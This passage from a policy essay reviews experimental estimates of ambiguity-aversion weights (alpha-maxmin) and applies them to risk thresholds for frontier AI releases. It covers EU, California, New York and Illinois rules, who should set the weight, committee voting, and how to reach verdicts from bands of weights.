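One way to estimate α is to find a matching probability. The experimenter offers a prize if an ambiguous event happens, such as drawing a purple ball from a box with unknown contents, and offers the same prize on a box with known odds. The known odds then go up or down until the person has no preference between the two boxes. The odds at that point are the matching probability, m. Because the prizes are the same, their utility cancels out, and under alpha-maxmin

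m = α × (lowest credible chance of winning) + (1 − α) × (highest credible chance of winning)

If the bet can only lose money, the worst case is the highest chance of losing, so α multiplies that chance instead. The formula is then the same as the weighted estimate for AI risk.

The experimenter sees m but not the credible range, and choices alone usually cannot separate the range's effect from α's. Some experimenters avoid the problem by assuming that people who know nothing about an urn consider every probability from 0 to 100% credible.

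Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, measure the range instead. To find someone's probability range for drawing a yellow chip from a bag, they offer bets on the chip and bets on an urn of 100 red and blue balls, with a guaranteed minimum number of each color. If at least 50 balls are red and at least 10 are blue, the chance of drawing red is between 50% and 90%. They adjust the minimums until the person is indifferent between betting on yellow and betting on red, and also between betting against yellow and betting on blue. The urn's range for red then equals the person's range for yellow, whatever their α, unless α is exactly one half. A matching probability then gives α.

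The method was tried on 233 students. In one experiment, students saw chips drawn from a bag, half of them green, before betting on the next chip. The median width of their ranges was 64 percentage points after four draws and 10 points after 100 draws. Other students stated a range directly, and the median width of those ranges was still 50 points after 100 draws.

This difference matters for AI because experts state their ranges and rarely bet on them. Suppose someone acts on a range of 45% to 55% with an α of 0.9, so their matching probability is 46%. If they state a range of 25% to 75%, an analyst who uses that range will calculate an α of only 0.58.

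### A survey of the American public

The largest of these estimates comes from *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015). It used answers from 2,991 members of the American Life Panel, a representative internet survey panel of US households. Each person chose between a box with known contents and one with unknown contents, for a real chance to win $15. The known odds then changed over up to four rounds to approach the matching probability.

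Three questions offered a win on one of two colours, one of ten, and nine of ten, respectively. A fourth involved a hypothetical loss of $15 on one of two colours.

| Question | Ambiguity averse | Neutral | Ambiguity seeking | Mean matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win on one of ten colours | 18.5% | 21.5% | 60.0% | 24.1% |
| Win on one of two colours | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 48.2% |
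| Win on nine of ten colours | 57.7% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 71.0% |
| Lose on one of two colours | 33.6% | 26.9% | 39.6% | 48.6% |

Most people sought ambiguity when a win was unlikely and avoided it when a win was likely. If they had considered every probability from 0 to 100% possible, m would equal 1 − α for every gain. The three means would then imply α values of 0.76, 0.52 and 0.29, so they cannot all reflect the same attitude.

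Dimmock and colleagues therefore used a narrower set of priors. They assumed that people start from a reference probability π, which is 10%, 50% or 90% in the three gain questions, but have only limited confidence in it. Their lack of confidence is δ, a number from 0 to 1. The credible range runs from (1 − δ)π to (1 − δ)π + δ, so it always has a width of δ, but it lies mostly above a low reference probability and mostly below a high one. Putting this range into the formula for m gives

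m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ

On a graph of m against π, this is a straight line with a slope of 1 − δ that meets the vertical axis at (1 − α)δ. The fitted line has a slope of 0.596 and meets the axis at 0.177, so δ is 0.404 and α is 1 − 0.177/0.404, or 0.56. For a win on one of ten colours, the credible range is 6% to 46%. Even a slightly pessimistic person likes that bet, because the range extends much further above 10% than below it. A single α can therefore fit all three gain questions. The estimate of α for the loss question is 0.46.

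When respondents faced a choice again with slightly different odds, 42% contradicted an earlier answer. This had little effect on the average, since α was 0.55 among those who answered both checks correctly.

The order of the questions mattered more. Half the respondents answered questions about known risks first, and their α was about 0.125 higher. The overall average was 0.56, so the two groups averaged roughly 0.50 and 0.62. Under a 3% limit, the hypothetical release with a range of 0.1% to 5% has a break-even α of 0.59, which lies between those averages, so question order could decide whether it passes.

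### Other estimates

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) had people divide a budget among three assets. Each asset paid out in a different one of three states, and only one state had a known probability. Holding equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets removed the ambiguity, because the payout was the same in either ambiguous state.

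We can infer people's α from the price at which they give up this protection. Suppose someone treats every division of the remaining probability between the two ambiguous states as credible. If their α is above one half, they will hold equal amounts of the two assets until one costs more than α/(1 − α) times as much as the other. This ratio is 1.5 for an α of 0.6. Dimmock and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.515 from the portfolio experiment. At that α, a price difference of just over 6% would be enough to make the person hold unequal amounts.

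People can differ widely even when the average is near one half. Ahn and colleagues could not reject ordinary expected utility for a majority of their subjects, but most of the rest departed from it significantly, some by avoiding ambiguity and some by seeking it.

Dimmock and colleagues also cite estimates of 0.556 for Chinese investors and 0.61 for 64 students who faced uncertainty about an unknown stock. Qiu and Weitzel (2016), in *Experimental evidence on valuation with multiple priors*, elicited each person's lowest and highest probabilities directly. People put about twice as much weight on the lowest as on the highest, so α was about 0.67. The table applies these averages to the hypothetical release.

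| Group and type of bet | α | Weighted estimate for a range of 0.1% to 5% | Verdict under a 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, losses | 0.463 | 2.37% | passes |
| Portfolio experiment | 0.515 | 2.62% | passes |
| Chinese investors | 0.556 | 2.82% | passes |
| US public, gains | 0.562 | 2.85% | passes |
| Students, unknown stock | 0.61 | 3.09% | fails |
| Directly elicited ranges | about 0.67 | 3.37% | fails |

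Under a 1% limit, the release fails at every one of these weights.

To apply an α measured from people's choices to AI, a regulator has to assume that people's α stays the same when the topic changes. Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023), in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, tested this assumption with 48 Australian students, who bet on the temperature in Canberra, the temperature in Paris and the attendance at a Barcelona football match. The average α did not differ significantly across the three topics. For about 60% of students, the largest difference between their own three values was less than 0.20.

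α varied by less than 0.20 for about 60% of people, which is good evidence that it is partly a stable trait. For the other 40% or so, it varied by at least 0.20, which is enough to move the weighted estimate by about 5 percentage points when the range is 0.1% to 25%. Temperatures and football crowds are also much more alike than either is to an AI catastrophe, so values of α measured on them may not apply to AI risk.

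### Losses, and unlikely losses

According to the survey, people are more optimistic about ambiguous losses than about ambiguous gains. Dimmock and colleagues call this reflection. It is a problem for a regulator because the same decision can often be described in terms of gains or losses. A safety review might ask about the chance of losing what society has now, or about the chance of keeping it. Under a limit of 2.5%, the hypothetical release passes with the survey's α for losses and fails with its α for gains.

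An AI catastrophe would be an unlikely loss, but the survey's only loss question had roughly even odds. Extending the model to unlikely losses gives a surprising result. For a loss, the matching probability is

m = (1 − δ)π + αδ

With the survey's estimates and a reference probability of 10%, m is about 25%, so people would accept a known 25% chance of losing to avoid an ambiguous chance they would put at around 10%. In this model, people avoid ambiguity whenever the reference probability of a loss is below α. Someone with an α of 0.46 therefore seeks ambiguity at even odds but strongly avoids it when the loss is unlikely.

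For a reference probability of 1%, m is still 19%, and it never falls below 18.7%, however unlikely the loss. Nearly all of this caution comes from the assumed range, which is 40 percentage points wide for every event and so extends to about 41% for a 1% risk. If a regulator took only the α of 0.46 from the survey and applied it to experts' range of 0.1% to 5%, the weighted estimate would be 2.4%. This estimate would keep the survey's mild optimism about losses but leave out the wide range that makes people cautious in the model.

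The 19% is extrapolated from a line fitted to three questions about gains and one about a hypothetical loss, not measured directly. It also assumes that people have the same δ for gains and losses. Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that people generally seek ambiguity for losses, but they don't separate likely losses from unlikely ones.

### Policymakers

Officials might have different attitudes from the public. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Forty-three were climate negotiators, and most of the rest represented campaign groups or worked in research. Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns, and could express indifference. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one person in 50 would play for real money.

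One of the other urns was Ellsberg's, with 100 balls in unknown proportions. Another urn's contents were also unknown, but one expert said all its balls were red and a second expert said all were black. A coin toss determined whether the last urn held 100 red balls or 100 black ones.

| Urn compared with the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
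| Unknown proportions | 46 | 22 | 12 |
| Two experts who disagree | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Coin toss | 24 | 41 | 15 |

People who treat red and black alike but prefer the 50–50 urn to one with unknown contents have an α above one half. By this test, 57.5% of the policymakers had an α above one half for Ellsberg's urn, compared with 70.4% of 189 students who made the same choices in a laboratory. Neither figure shows how far above one half their weights were.

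The urn with two experts most resembles a dispute about AI risk, and people did not always treat it like Ellsberg's urn. Eight policymakers preferred the 50–50 urn in one of these comparisons and the unknown urn in the other, which is hard to explain with a single α.

The coin toss helps show whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. It gives exactly a 50% chance of either colour, so someone who prefers the 50–50 urn may be having trouble with a two-stage probability. But 22 of the 46 ambiguity-averse policymakers were indifferent between these two urns, so an inability to do the calculation doesn't explain the caution of about half the group.

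Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that there is little evidence linking choices between urns to decisions outside the laboratory. The policymakers were also betting for themselves, and a negotiator who would avoid an ambiguous urn with €50 at stake might be either more or less cautious when deciding for a country.

### Whether people follow the rule at all

An estimate of α is useful only if alpha-maxmin describes people's choices reasonably well. The main competitor to alpha-maxmin is the smooth ambiguity model, which assigns a probability to each credible distribution and takes a weighted average over all of them, after a transformation that can make bad cases count for more. Estimates between the extremes therefore also affect the result.

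Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2014), in *Discriminating between Models of Ambiguity Attitude*, found a choice for which the two models make different predictions. They told 97 students that a deck of ten cards would contain either one or four spades and, independently, either one or four hearts. A bet on either suit alone therefore has a 10% or 40% chance of winning. A mixed bet wins if the card drawn is a spade or a heart and the roll of a die is even. Its chance of winning is 10% if both numbers are low, 40% if both are high, and 25% if one is low and the other high.

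All three bets have the same worst case and the same best case, so alpha-maxmin implies indifference between them at every α. Under the smooth model, an ambiguity-averse person prefers the mixed bet because it protects against being wrong about one suit.

In a separate choice, 31 students showed ambiguity aversion. On average, they valued the mixed bet €1.06 more than the simple bets, for a prize of €20. Twenty-one of them valued the mixed bet more highly, and only three valued it the same. With a second deck, in which the numbers of spades and hearts were always equal and mixing gave no protection, the average difference was only €0.12.

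The smooth model did not fit everyone either. Across all 97 students, it correctly predicted the direction of preference for the mixed bet in only 55% of cases, compared with 31% for alpha-maxmin, and the 16 ambiguity-seeking students showed no clear pattern. But α is supposed to measure the caution of the ambiguity-averse students, and among them the smooth model was right for 68% and alpha-maxmin for only 10%. Many of these students would presumably also want the monitoring system that cuts only a middle estimate of AI risk, even though that system has no value under alpha-maxmin.

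Switching to the smooth model would not give a better value of α. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) note in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity* that the two models' measures of ambiguity attitude cannot be meaningfully compared.

### From private bets to public policy

Even a perfect estimate would only describe how people choose. To use it, a regulator also has to assume that a public body should be as pessimistic as the people it serves, and there are good reasons to doubt this for catastrophes. Someone who loses $15 on an ambiguous box can easily recover and has harmed nobody else. The same person could reasonably want much more caution about an irreversible loss to millions of people who had no say in the decision.

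Some of what the experiments measure looks like error, too. A regulator has no reason to become more pessimistic because a questionnaire began with questions about known risks. It also should not copy people's weak response to differences in probability. Under the survey's formula for losses, cutting the reference probability from 10% to 1% lowers the matching probability only from about 25% to 19%, so a regulator that used it would give little credit to a company that made its system ten times safer.

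The best reply is the democratic argument that the public's attitude should count because the public would bear much of the risk. If α is a value judgement, the regulator can't get it from expertise in AI. An official who ignores the public's attitude will be using someone else's, probably their own.

This reply is most convincing for attitudes that people keep after they understand the consequences, as many of Ellsberg's respondents did. It supports asking the public directly about catastrophic risks more than it supports using a number from $15 bets. It also doesn't resolve what to do when the public is divided. In the American survey, 52% of respondents avoided ambiguity at even odds and 38% sought it, so an average α of 0.56 would be too low for many people and too high for many others.

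The evidence can at least narrow the choice of α. If a central office set benchmark values, as Farber proposed, it could start with the averages from these experiments, which run from 0.46 to about 0.67. For the four published AI risk ranges and four limits compared earlier, the verdict depended on α in 11 combinations. In 10 of them, every α between 0.46 and 0.67 leads to rejection. The exception is the range of 0.12% to 20% with a limit of 10%, where the break-even α is just under 0.50.

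The evidence can settle many cases despite its flaws because most of the break-evens are far below one half. It cannot settle the hypothetical release under a 3% limit, because the break-even of 0.59 falls between the estimates. It also does not prove that a regulator's α must be at least 0.46, since a public body might have good reasons to be more optimistic than its citizens. But a regulator would need an α below 0.04 to approve a deployment with a range of 0.1% to 25% under a 1% limit, and would have to explain why it should be so much more optimistic than the average person in any of these experiments.

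## Who sets the weight for frontier AI, and who should?

Nobody currently has to give such an explanation. In the European Union, California and New York, companies write their own tests for acceptable risk, and the rules for those tests don't cover how to weigh optimistic estimates against pessimistic ones. In practice, each developer sets α for its own releases, usually without naming it.

### The European safety margin

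The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring a pessimism weight. It is part of a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that companies can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk from a model and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can report an estimate as a score such as "moderate" or as a range of percentages, but the code has no rule for deciding from a range whether a risk is acceptable.

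The code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people find ways around. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the code doesn't fix its size. One of the code's opening principles recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor, which favours caution but doesn't specify how much.

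Adding a safety margin to a risk estimate can have the same effect as raising α. The hypothetical release has a credible risk range of 0.1% to 5%. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1%, and it doubles that figure to be safe. It then judges the release as if the risk were 2%, which is the weighted estimate at an α of 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. A fivefold margin corresponds to an α of 1, and no margin corresponds to an α of about 0.18. A company that chose a high α and then added a margin for the same uncertainty would count that uncertainty twice.

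Companies must justify their margins in a report to the European AI Office and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This lets the office question a margin that looks too small, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must define their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release. This requirement protects the limit better than the weight. With a limit fixed at 3%, a company could still approve the hypothetical release by choosing any α up to 0.59 after seeing the estimates.

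### The American state laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer does not have to publish the range of estimates it considered or how it weighed them. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

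The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly the same topics for a framework, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This gives developers a reason to stay vague, because the state could penalise a developer that published an α of 0.8 and then used 0.5, but would have no such case against one that never published a weight.

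New York's definition of catastrophic risk also requires a judgement about uncertainty. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A 5% chance of such an incident is presumably material, but some people would dismiss a 0.1% chance. A developer whose credible estimates range from 0.1% to 5% has to decide how to weigh them before it knows whether the definition applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risk".

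Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits, which begin in 2028 at the earliest. If an audit only checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, a developer whose framework doesn't mention α could presumably pass whatever weight it used.

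Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If that authority covers the content of frameworks, the office could require developers to state a range and a weight.

### The weight inside a "low" rating

A developer that never mentions α still uses something like it whenever it reduces conflicting estimates to one rating. Suppose a developer calls a risk "low" below 1%, "moderate" from 1% to 3%, and "high" above 3%. If the estimates range from 0.1% to 5%, the rating is low when α is below 0.18, moderate when α is between 0.18 and 0.59, and high when α is above 0.59.

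Someone who sees only a "low" rating cannot tell whether the developer put little weight on the 5% estimate or decided that it was not credible. Even with equal weights, the rating would be low if the highest credible estimate were below 1.9%. Critics can use evidence to challenge the dismissal of an estimate, but a dispute about the weight is mostly about values, so critics who see only the rating don't know which kind of argument to make.

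The weight is even harder to see in thresholds based on capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller developer, had published by then. All centred on dangerous capabilities and set thresholds at which the company would need more safeguards. The companies may have changed their frameworks since.

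Suppose a company tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge and wants to keep the risk below 1%, but analysts disagree about how dangerous each score is. The score it sets as a threshold can then depend on α.

| Test score | Credible range for catastrophe | Break-even α under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01% to 0.5% | passes at every α |
| 60 | 0.05% to 2% | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.1% to 5% | 0.18 |

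A company with an α of 0.3 could release a model without further safeguards if it scored 60, but not if it scored 80. With an α of 0.6, the company would need those safeguards at a score below 60. If the company publishes a threshold of 70, outsiders see a number from a technical test and may not realise that a more cautious company with the same evidence would have chosen 50.

### Who has the best claim?

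Developers know their models best, and Buhl and colleagues favour letting them choose how to demonstrate safety, partly because this draws on their expertise and resources. But Koessler and colleagues point out that while companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. And if α is an attitude rather than a belief, knowing more about a model helps a developer set the credible range but gives the developer no special authority to choose the weight.

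A developer also earns the revenue from a release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. This conflict of interest could distort the range, the limit and α, but α is the easiest to distort. Outsiders can check a low estimate against test results and compare a limit with the one the company published earlier, but no test result can show that an α of 0.1 is false.

An independent reviewer has less to gain from any particular release and could apply the same weight to every company. Buhl and colleagues describe how this might work through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

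Reviewers also have a commercial interest if developers choose and pay them, as developers will under the Illinois law. An auditor known for a high α might lose clients to one with a lower α. And no one exposed to the risk has authorised an auditor to decide how much caution they deserve.

A safety case can also lead a reviewer to an α of 1 unintentionally, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case limits the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in 10 million per year. With a limit that strict, α would matter only if someone credible put the risk below it.

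Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits, because companies impose risk on people outside the company. The same reasoning applies to α. Regulators also have experience expressing caution in numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths, but one in 10 million for 100 deaths. Ten times as many deaths require a probability 100 times lower, so the rule is deliberately stricter on large accidents than a limit on expected deaths would be. The rule reflects aversion to large disasters rather than to ambiguity, but it is a precedent for publishing this kind of attitude as a formula.

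When regulators decide on their own, however, they reach very different answers. In a survey of industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Regulators may also lack staff who understand frontier AI. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

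Political pressure could push a regulator's α in either direction. Voters will blame an official for a disaster but seldom for a medical advance that arrived late, which encourages pessimism. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign rivals may encourage optimism.

A legislature has more democratic authority, and some consequences of α seem to call for that authority. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* describes a planner who can either fully protect two of three buildings against an earthquake or give each building a two-thirds chance of surviving. On average, one building collapses under either plan. It is always the same building under the first plan. Under the second, nobody knows whether the buildings would tend to fall together, so the chance of losing all three could be anywhere between zero and one third.

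A planner who cares most about avoiding the loss of all three buildings would put the chance of that loss at α/3 under the equal plan and at zero under the plan that leaves one building unprotected. The planner would therefore prefer the second plan whenever α is above zero. A government deciding which hospitals and power stations to defend against AI-assisted attacks could face the same choice, and the people in the unprotected building would reasonably expect that choice to be made by someone they could vote out.

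But legislatures act slowly and rarely deal in technical detail. California's experience suggests that they may not want to set the weight. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 then left thresholds to developers. A statute that fixed α without fixing the range would also be easy to evade. A state legislature answers only to its own voters, while a model released in California could cause harm anywhere.

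The remaining candidates are the people exposed to the risk. Consent is a recognised basis for accepting a danger, and asking the public directly comes closer to it than relying on any official. The European code already lists surveys and community consultations as methods for gathering information about a risk, but not for deciding how much caution it deserves. A survey is still a weak form of consent, because a majority cannot consent for the minority and pollsters cannot reach future generations. Measured attitudes also shift with the order of the questions, as they did in the American survey.

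These considerations favour dividing the work. Developers can supply the evidence, and independent experts can determine which estimates are credible. A regulator with legal authority can then consult informed members of the public and set α publicly. The present arrangement is the weakest, because the party with the most to gain from a release chooses the weight and need not disclose it.

### Farber's benchmark

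Farber suggested that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, set benchmark values of α and issue rules for testing how much a result depends on α. Agencies could depart from the benchmarks, but OMB would review important departures to see whether the agency's optimism or pessimism fit the administration's policy. He thought officials might narrow the possible values by using evidence about how people handle ambiguity or by developing norms through experience.

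The proposal would fill a gap in the guidance agencies had. Farber noted in 2022 that OMB's instructions were almost 20 years old. They told agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when nobody could say how likely each one was, but not what to do with the results. Two agencies could therefore follow the instructions and still treat the same range in opposite ways.

Farber bases his case for letting officials decide on the three questions they must answer under the rule, which are what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst is, and how to balance the two. In 2022 he added that legislators, journalists and independent experts could check the answers, which he considered good for society even if agencies did not always like it.

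This is persuasive for the question about balance. The other two questions are harder for an official to answer alone, because whether an outcome is plausible is largely factual. An official could also use them to get around the benchmark. With a benchmark of 0.6, the hypothetical release has a weighted estimate of 3.04%, just over the 3% limit. An official who decides that the worst credible estimate is 4.5% instead of 5% gets 2.74%, and can approve the release while reporting that the agency used the standard weight.

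Tying α to the administration's policy makes someone answerable for it, but the weight could change after each election, when it may be too late to undo an earlier release.

Farber designed the system for federal agencies, whereas under the state laws companies decide on their own releases. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a published benchmark, with companies required to use it or explain why they haven't. The European AI Office is well placed to try this, because companies that follow the code already have to send it the details of their safety margins. The office could compare those margins with the benchmark and see which companies were consistently more optimistic than the rest.

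### Combining the weights of several people

A commission, an expert panel or a company's board may have to set α as a group. In the simplest case, the members agree on a credible range and a limit and differ only in α. The break-even α is then the same for all of them, and each member approves a release if their own α is no higher than that.

When a committee has an odd number of members, the median α determines the result of a majority vote. If the median is at or below the break-even, more than half of the members approve. Suppose three members have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the break-even is 0.2. The median is 0.1, so the release passes by two votes to one. If the committee averaged its weights instead, it would get about 0.37 and reject the release.

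For the range of 0.1% to 5%, a break-even weight of 0.2 corresponds to a limit of 1.08%. The members' weighted estimates are 0.59%, 0.59% and 4.51%, which average 1.90%. Because the range is the same for everyone, averaging these estimates gives the same result as averaging the weights first. The vote and the average differ because the vote depends only on which side of the limit each estimate falls, while the average also depends on how far each estimate is from the limit. The third member would have voted the same way with an α of 0.21.

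Averaging rewards exaggeration, even though it seems fair to take account of how strongly people hold their views. If the third member's true α is 0.25, honest answers would average 0.15 and the release would pass. By claiming an α of 0.45, this member could raise the average to about 0.22 and block the release alone. In a majority vote, this member would gain nothing by exaggerating, since someone with an α of 0.25 already votes against the release and has only one vote.

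A committee can give cautious members more influence by requiring more than a simple majority. If approval takes k votes, the member with the kth-lowest α decides the outcome. On a nine-member committee, requiring seven votes instead of five shifts the decision from the member with the fifth-lowest α to the one with the seventh-lowest, and requiring unanimity gives it to the most pessimistic member. Whoever writes the voting rule therefore partly sets the committee's pessimism, perhaps before anyone has mentioned α. Anyone who thinks that people exposed to a catastrophe should have to consent to the risk has a reason to prefer a higher requirement.

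The median result breaks down when members also have different ranges. In this example, the limit is 3%:

| Member | α | Credible range | Weighted estimate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0% to 2% | 1.8% | approve |
| Second | 0.2 | 0% to 10% | 2% | approve |
| Third | 0.9 | 0% to 10% | 9% | reject |

The release passes by two votes to one. But if the committee had voted separately on α and the range, one majority would have supported an α of 0.9 and a different majority a range of 0% to 10%. Those values give a weighted estimate of 9%, three times the limit. Theorists call this a discursive dilemma, in which the majority positions on each premise lead to a conclusion that the majority rejects.

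Averaging no longer gives a single answer either. The average α is 0.67 and the average top of the range is 7.3%, which together give 4.9%. Averaging the three weighted estimates gives 4.3%. If the limit were 4.5%, the committee's verdict would depend on which method it used.

Members who adopt a common range may need to change their α. Regulators A and B from the earlier comparison both treat a deployment as having a 15% risk, so both would approve it under a limit of 17%. If A adopts B's range of 0% to 20% but keeps its α of 1, A's estimate rises to 20%, and A would vote to reject the deployment while B would still approve it. To keep its original estimate, A would have to lower its α to 0.75. Members should therefore state their weights only after they have agreed on a range.

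A committee can avoid the problem by voting only on whether to approve the release. If members share a limit, a majority approves when the median weighted estimate, 2% in the example, is within it. If their limits differ too, a majority approves when the median ratio of estimate to limit is at most 1. This vote counts each member's overall judgement, but the committee has no α to publish or apply to the next release, so a company can't predict its decisions from a stated policy.

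A committee that votes first on the range and then on the weight produces a public standard of the kind Farber wanted, but it sometimes rejects a release that most members would have approved. A chair who knows the members' views could pick whichever procedure gives the result the chair prefers, so the committee needs to choose its procedure before it sees the estimates for a particular system.

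## What can a safety review conclude when no single weight is agreed?

Reviewers who cannot agree on α may still agree on a band of acceptable weights, which is often enough to reach a verdict. They fix the band before seeing any estimates, then calculate the break-even α for the release. The release fails at every weight in the band if the break-even is below it, and passes at every weight if the break-even is above it. The disagreement about α affects the verdict only when the break-even falls inside the band.

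Suppose the reviewers of the hypothetical release, with its range of 0.1% to 5%, accept any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. This band is an illustration, though it contains the experimental averages of 0.46 to 0.67. The weighted estimate is 1.57% at a weight of 0.3 and 3.53% at a weight of 0.7.

| Acceptance limit | Break-even α | Verdict for weights from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | fails at every weight |
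| 2% | 0.39 | contested: passes up to 0.39, fails above it |
| 3% | 0.59 | contested: passes up to 0.59, fails above it |
| 4% | 0.80 | passes at every weight |

Under a 1% limit, a mild optimist with a pessimism weight of 0.3 and a pessimist with a weight of 0.7 would both reject. Under a 2% limit they disagree, because only weights above 0.39 lead to rejection. About 78% of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 lies above that break-even, but this doesn't make rejection 78% likely to be right, because the reviewers have not said how probable each weight is or how many people hold it.

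A band of weights helps only if it excludes some of them. If the band ran from 0 to 1, nearly every case with a limit inside the credible range would be contested. Whoever has the authority to set the band therefore has to rule out some attitudes as too reckless or too timid for a public decision, which is easier than defending a single number.

### What the verdict has to state

Readers can't interpret a break-even of 0.18 without knowing the range, the limit, and whether the limit applies to total or added risk. Suppose everyone agrees that holding the system back carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The added risk then runs from −0.9 to 4 percentage points. A limit of 1 point on added risk has a break-even of 1.9/4.9, or 0.39, while a 1% limit on total risk has a break-even of 0.18. A reader who confused the two limits could therefore mistake a contested case for a clear rejection.

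A usable verdict could state only that the credible probability of the release causing a catastrophe runs from 0.1% to 5%, the limit on total risk is 1%, the break-even α is 0.18, and the release fails at every weight in the band of 0.3 to 0.7 adopted before testing began. The reviewers should attach the estimates they excluded from the range and their reasons.

The verdict also needs an expiry condition, because a model can become more capable after its release. In the illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for some further training and for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software built around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case. A break-even needs an expiry condition too, since a more capable model may have a different range.

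Reviewers should also say which uncertainties α covers. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) describes a climate model in which aversion to ambiguity about warming and its damage leads to larger emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions leads to smaller ones. Similarly, more pessimism about an AI system's dangers counts against releasing it, but more pessimism about the dangers of holding it back counts in favour of release.

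It is possible to turn the band back into a single weight. Hope and colleagues point out that each weight in a band gives its own weighted estimate, so the band turns the original range into a narrower one. Applying the band again narrows the range further, and repeating this forever leaves one figure. If the band runs from a to b, the equivalent weight is

a / (1 − (b − a))

For the band of 0.3 to 0.7, the equivalent weight is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The hypothetical release would then have a weighted estimate of 2.55% and fail under a 2% limit, and readers would not learn that some acceptable weights supported approval. The formula also gives strange results for wide bands. For a band from 0 to 0.9, the equivalent weight is 0, so a group that had ruled out only extreme pessimism would ignore the worst estimate.

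### Precedents in policy studies

Energy and climate researchers have reported results for a range of attitudes to ambiguity. The closest precedent is *Setting Environmental Policy When Experts Disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014), which used 14 experts' estimates of what solar electricity would cost in 2030 if the European Union kept its research spending constant, raised it by half or doubled it.

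Athanassoglou and Bosetti started with equal weights on the experts and let the weights move away from equality by up to a distance b. They found the best and worst expected payoffs within that limit and combined them using α. At b = 0 the method uses only the experts' average, and at the maximum b a single expert can receive all the weight. They wrote that b and α may have no objectively correct values, so they preferred to examine a reasonable range of both. For readers who reject ambiguity aversion as a basis for rational choice, they offered the method as "a kind of structured sensitivity analysis".

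They concluded that doubling the spending would probably bring large rewards even allowing for the experts' disagreement. The 50% increase would probably always rank below at least one of the other options, doubling or no change. A government could therefore drop the middle option without choosing an α.

With a small b, their method can exclude every expert's own view, a weakness that matters for AI. If one expert thinks a container of water is freezing and another thinks it is boiling, a small b admits only mixtures that imply the water is tepid. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned expert puts it at 25%, a small b admits only estimates near 12.55%, which neither believes. A reviewer should make b large enough to include both experts' figures.

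Varying the range along with α can change the result more than varying α alone. The table shows the results of varying both for the hypothetical release under a 2% limit.

| Highest credible estimate | Break-even α | Verdict for weights from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.79 | passes at every weight |
| 5% | 0.39 | contested |
| 10% | 0.19 | fails at every weight |

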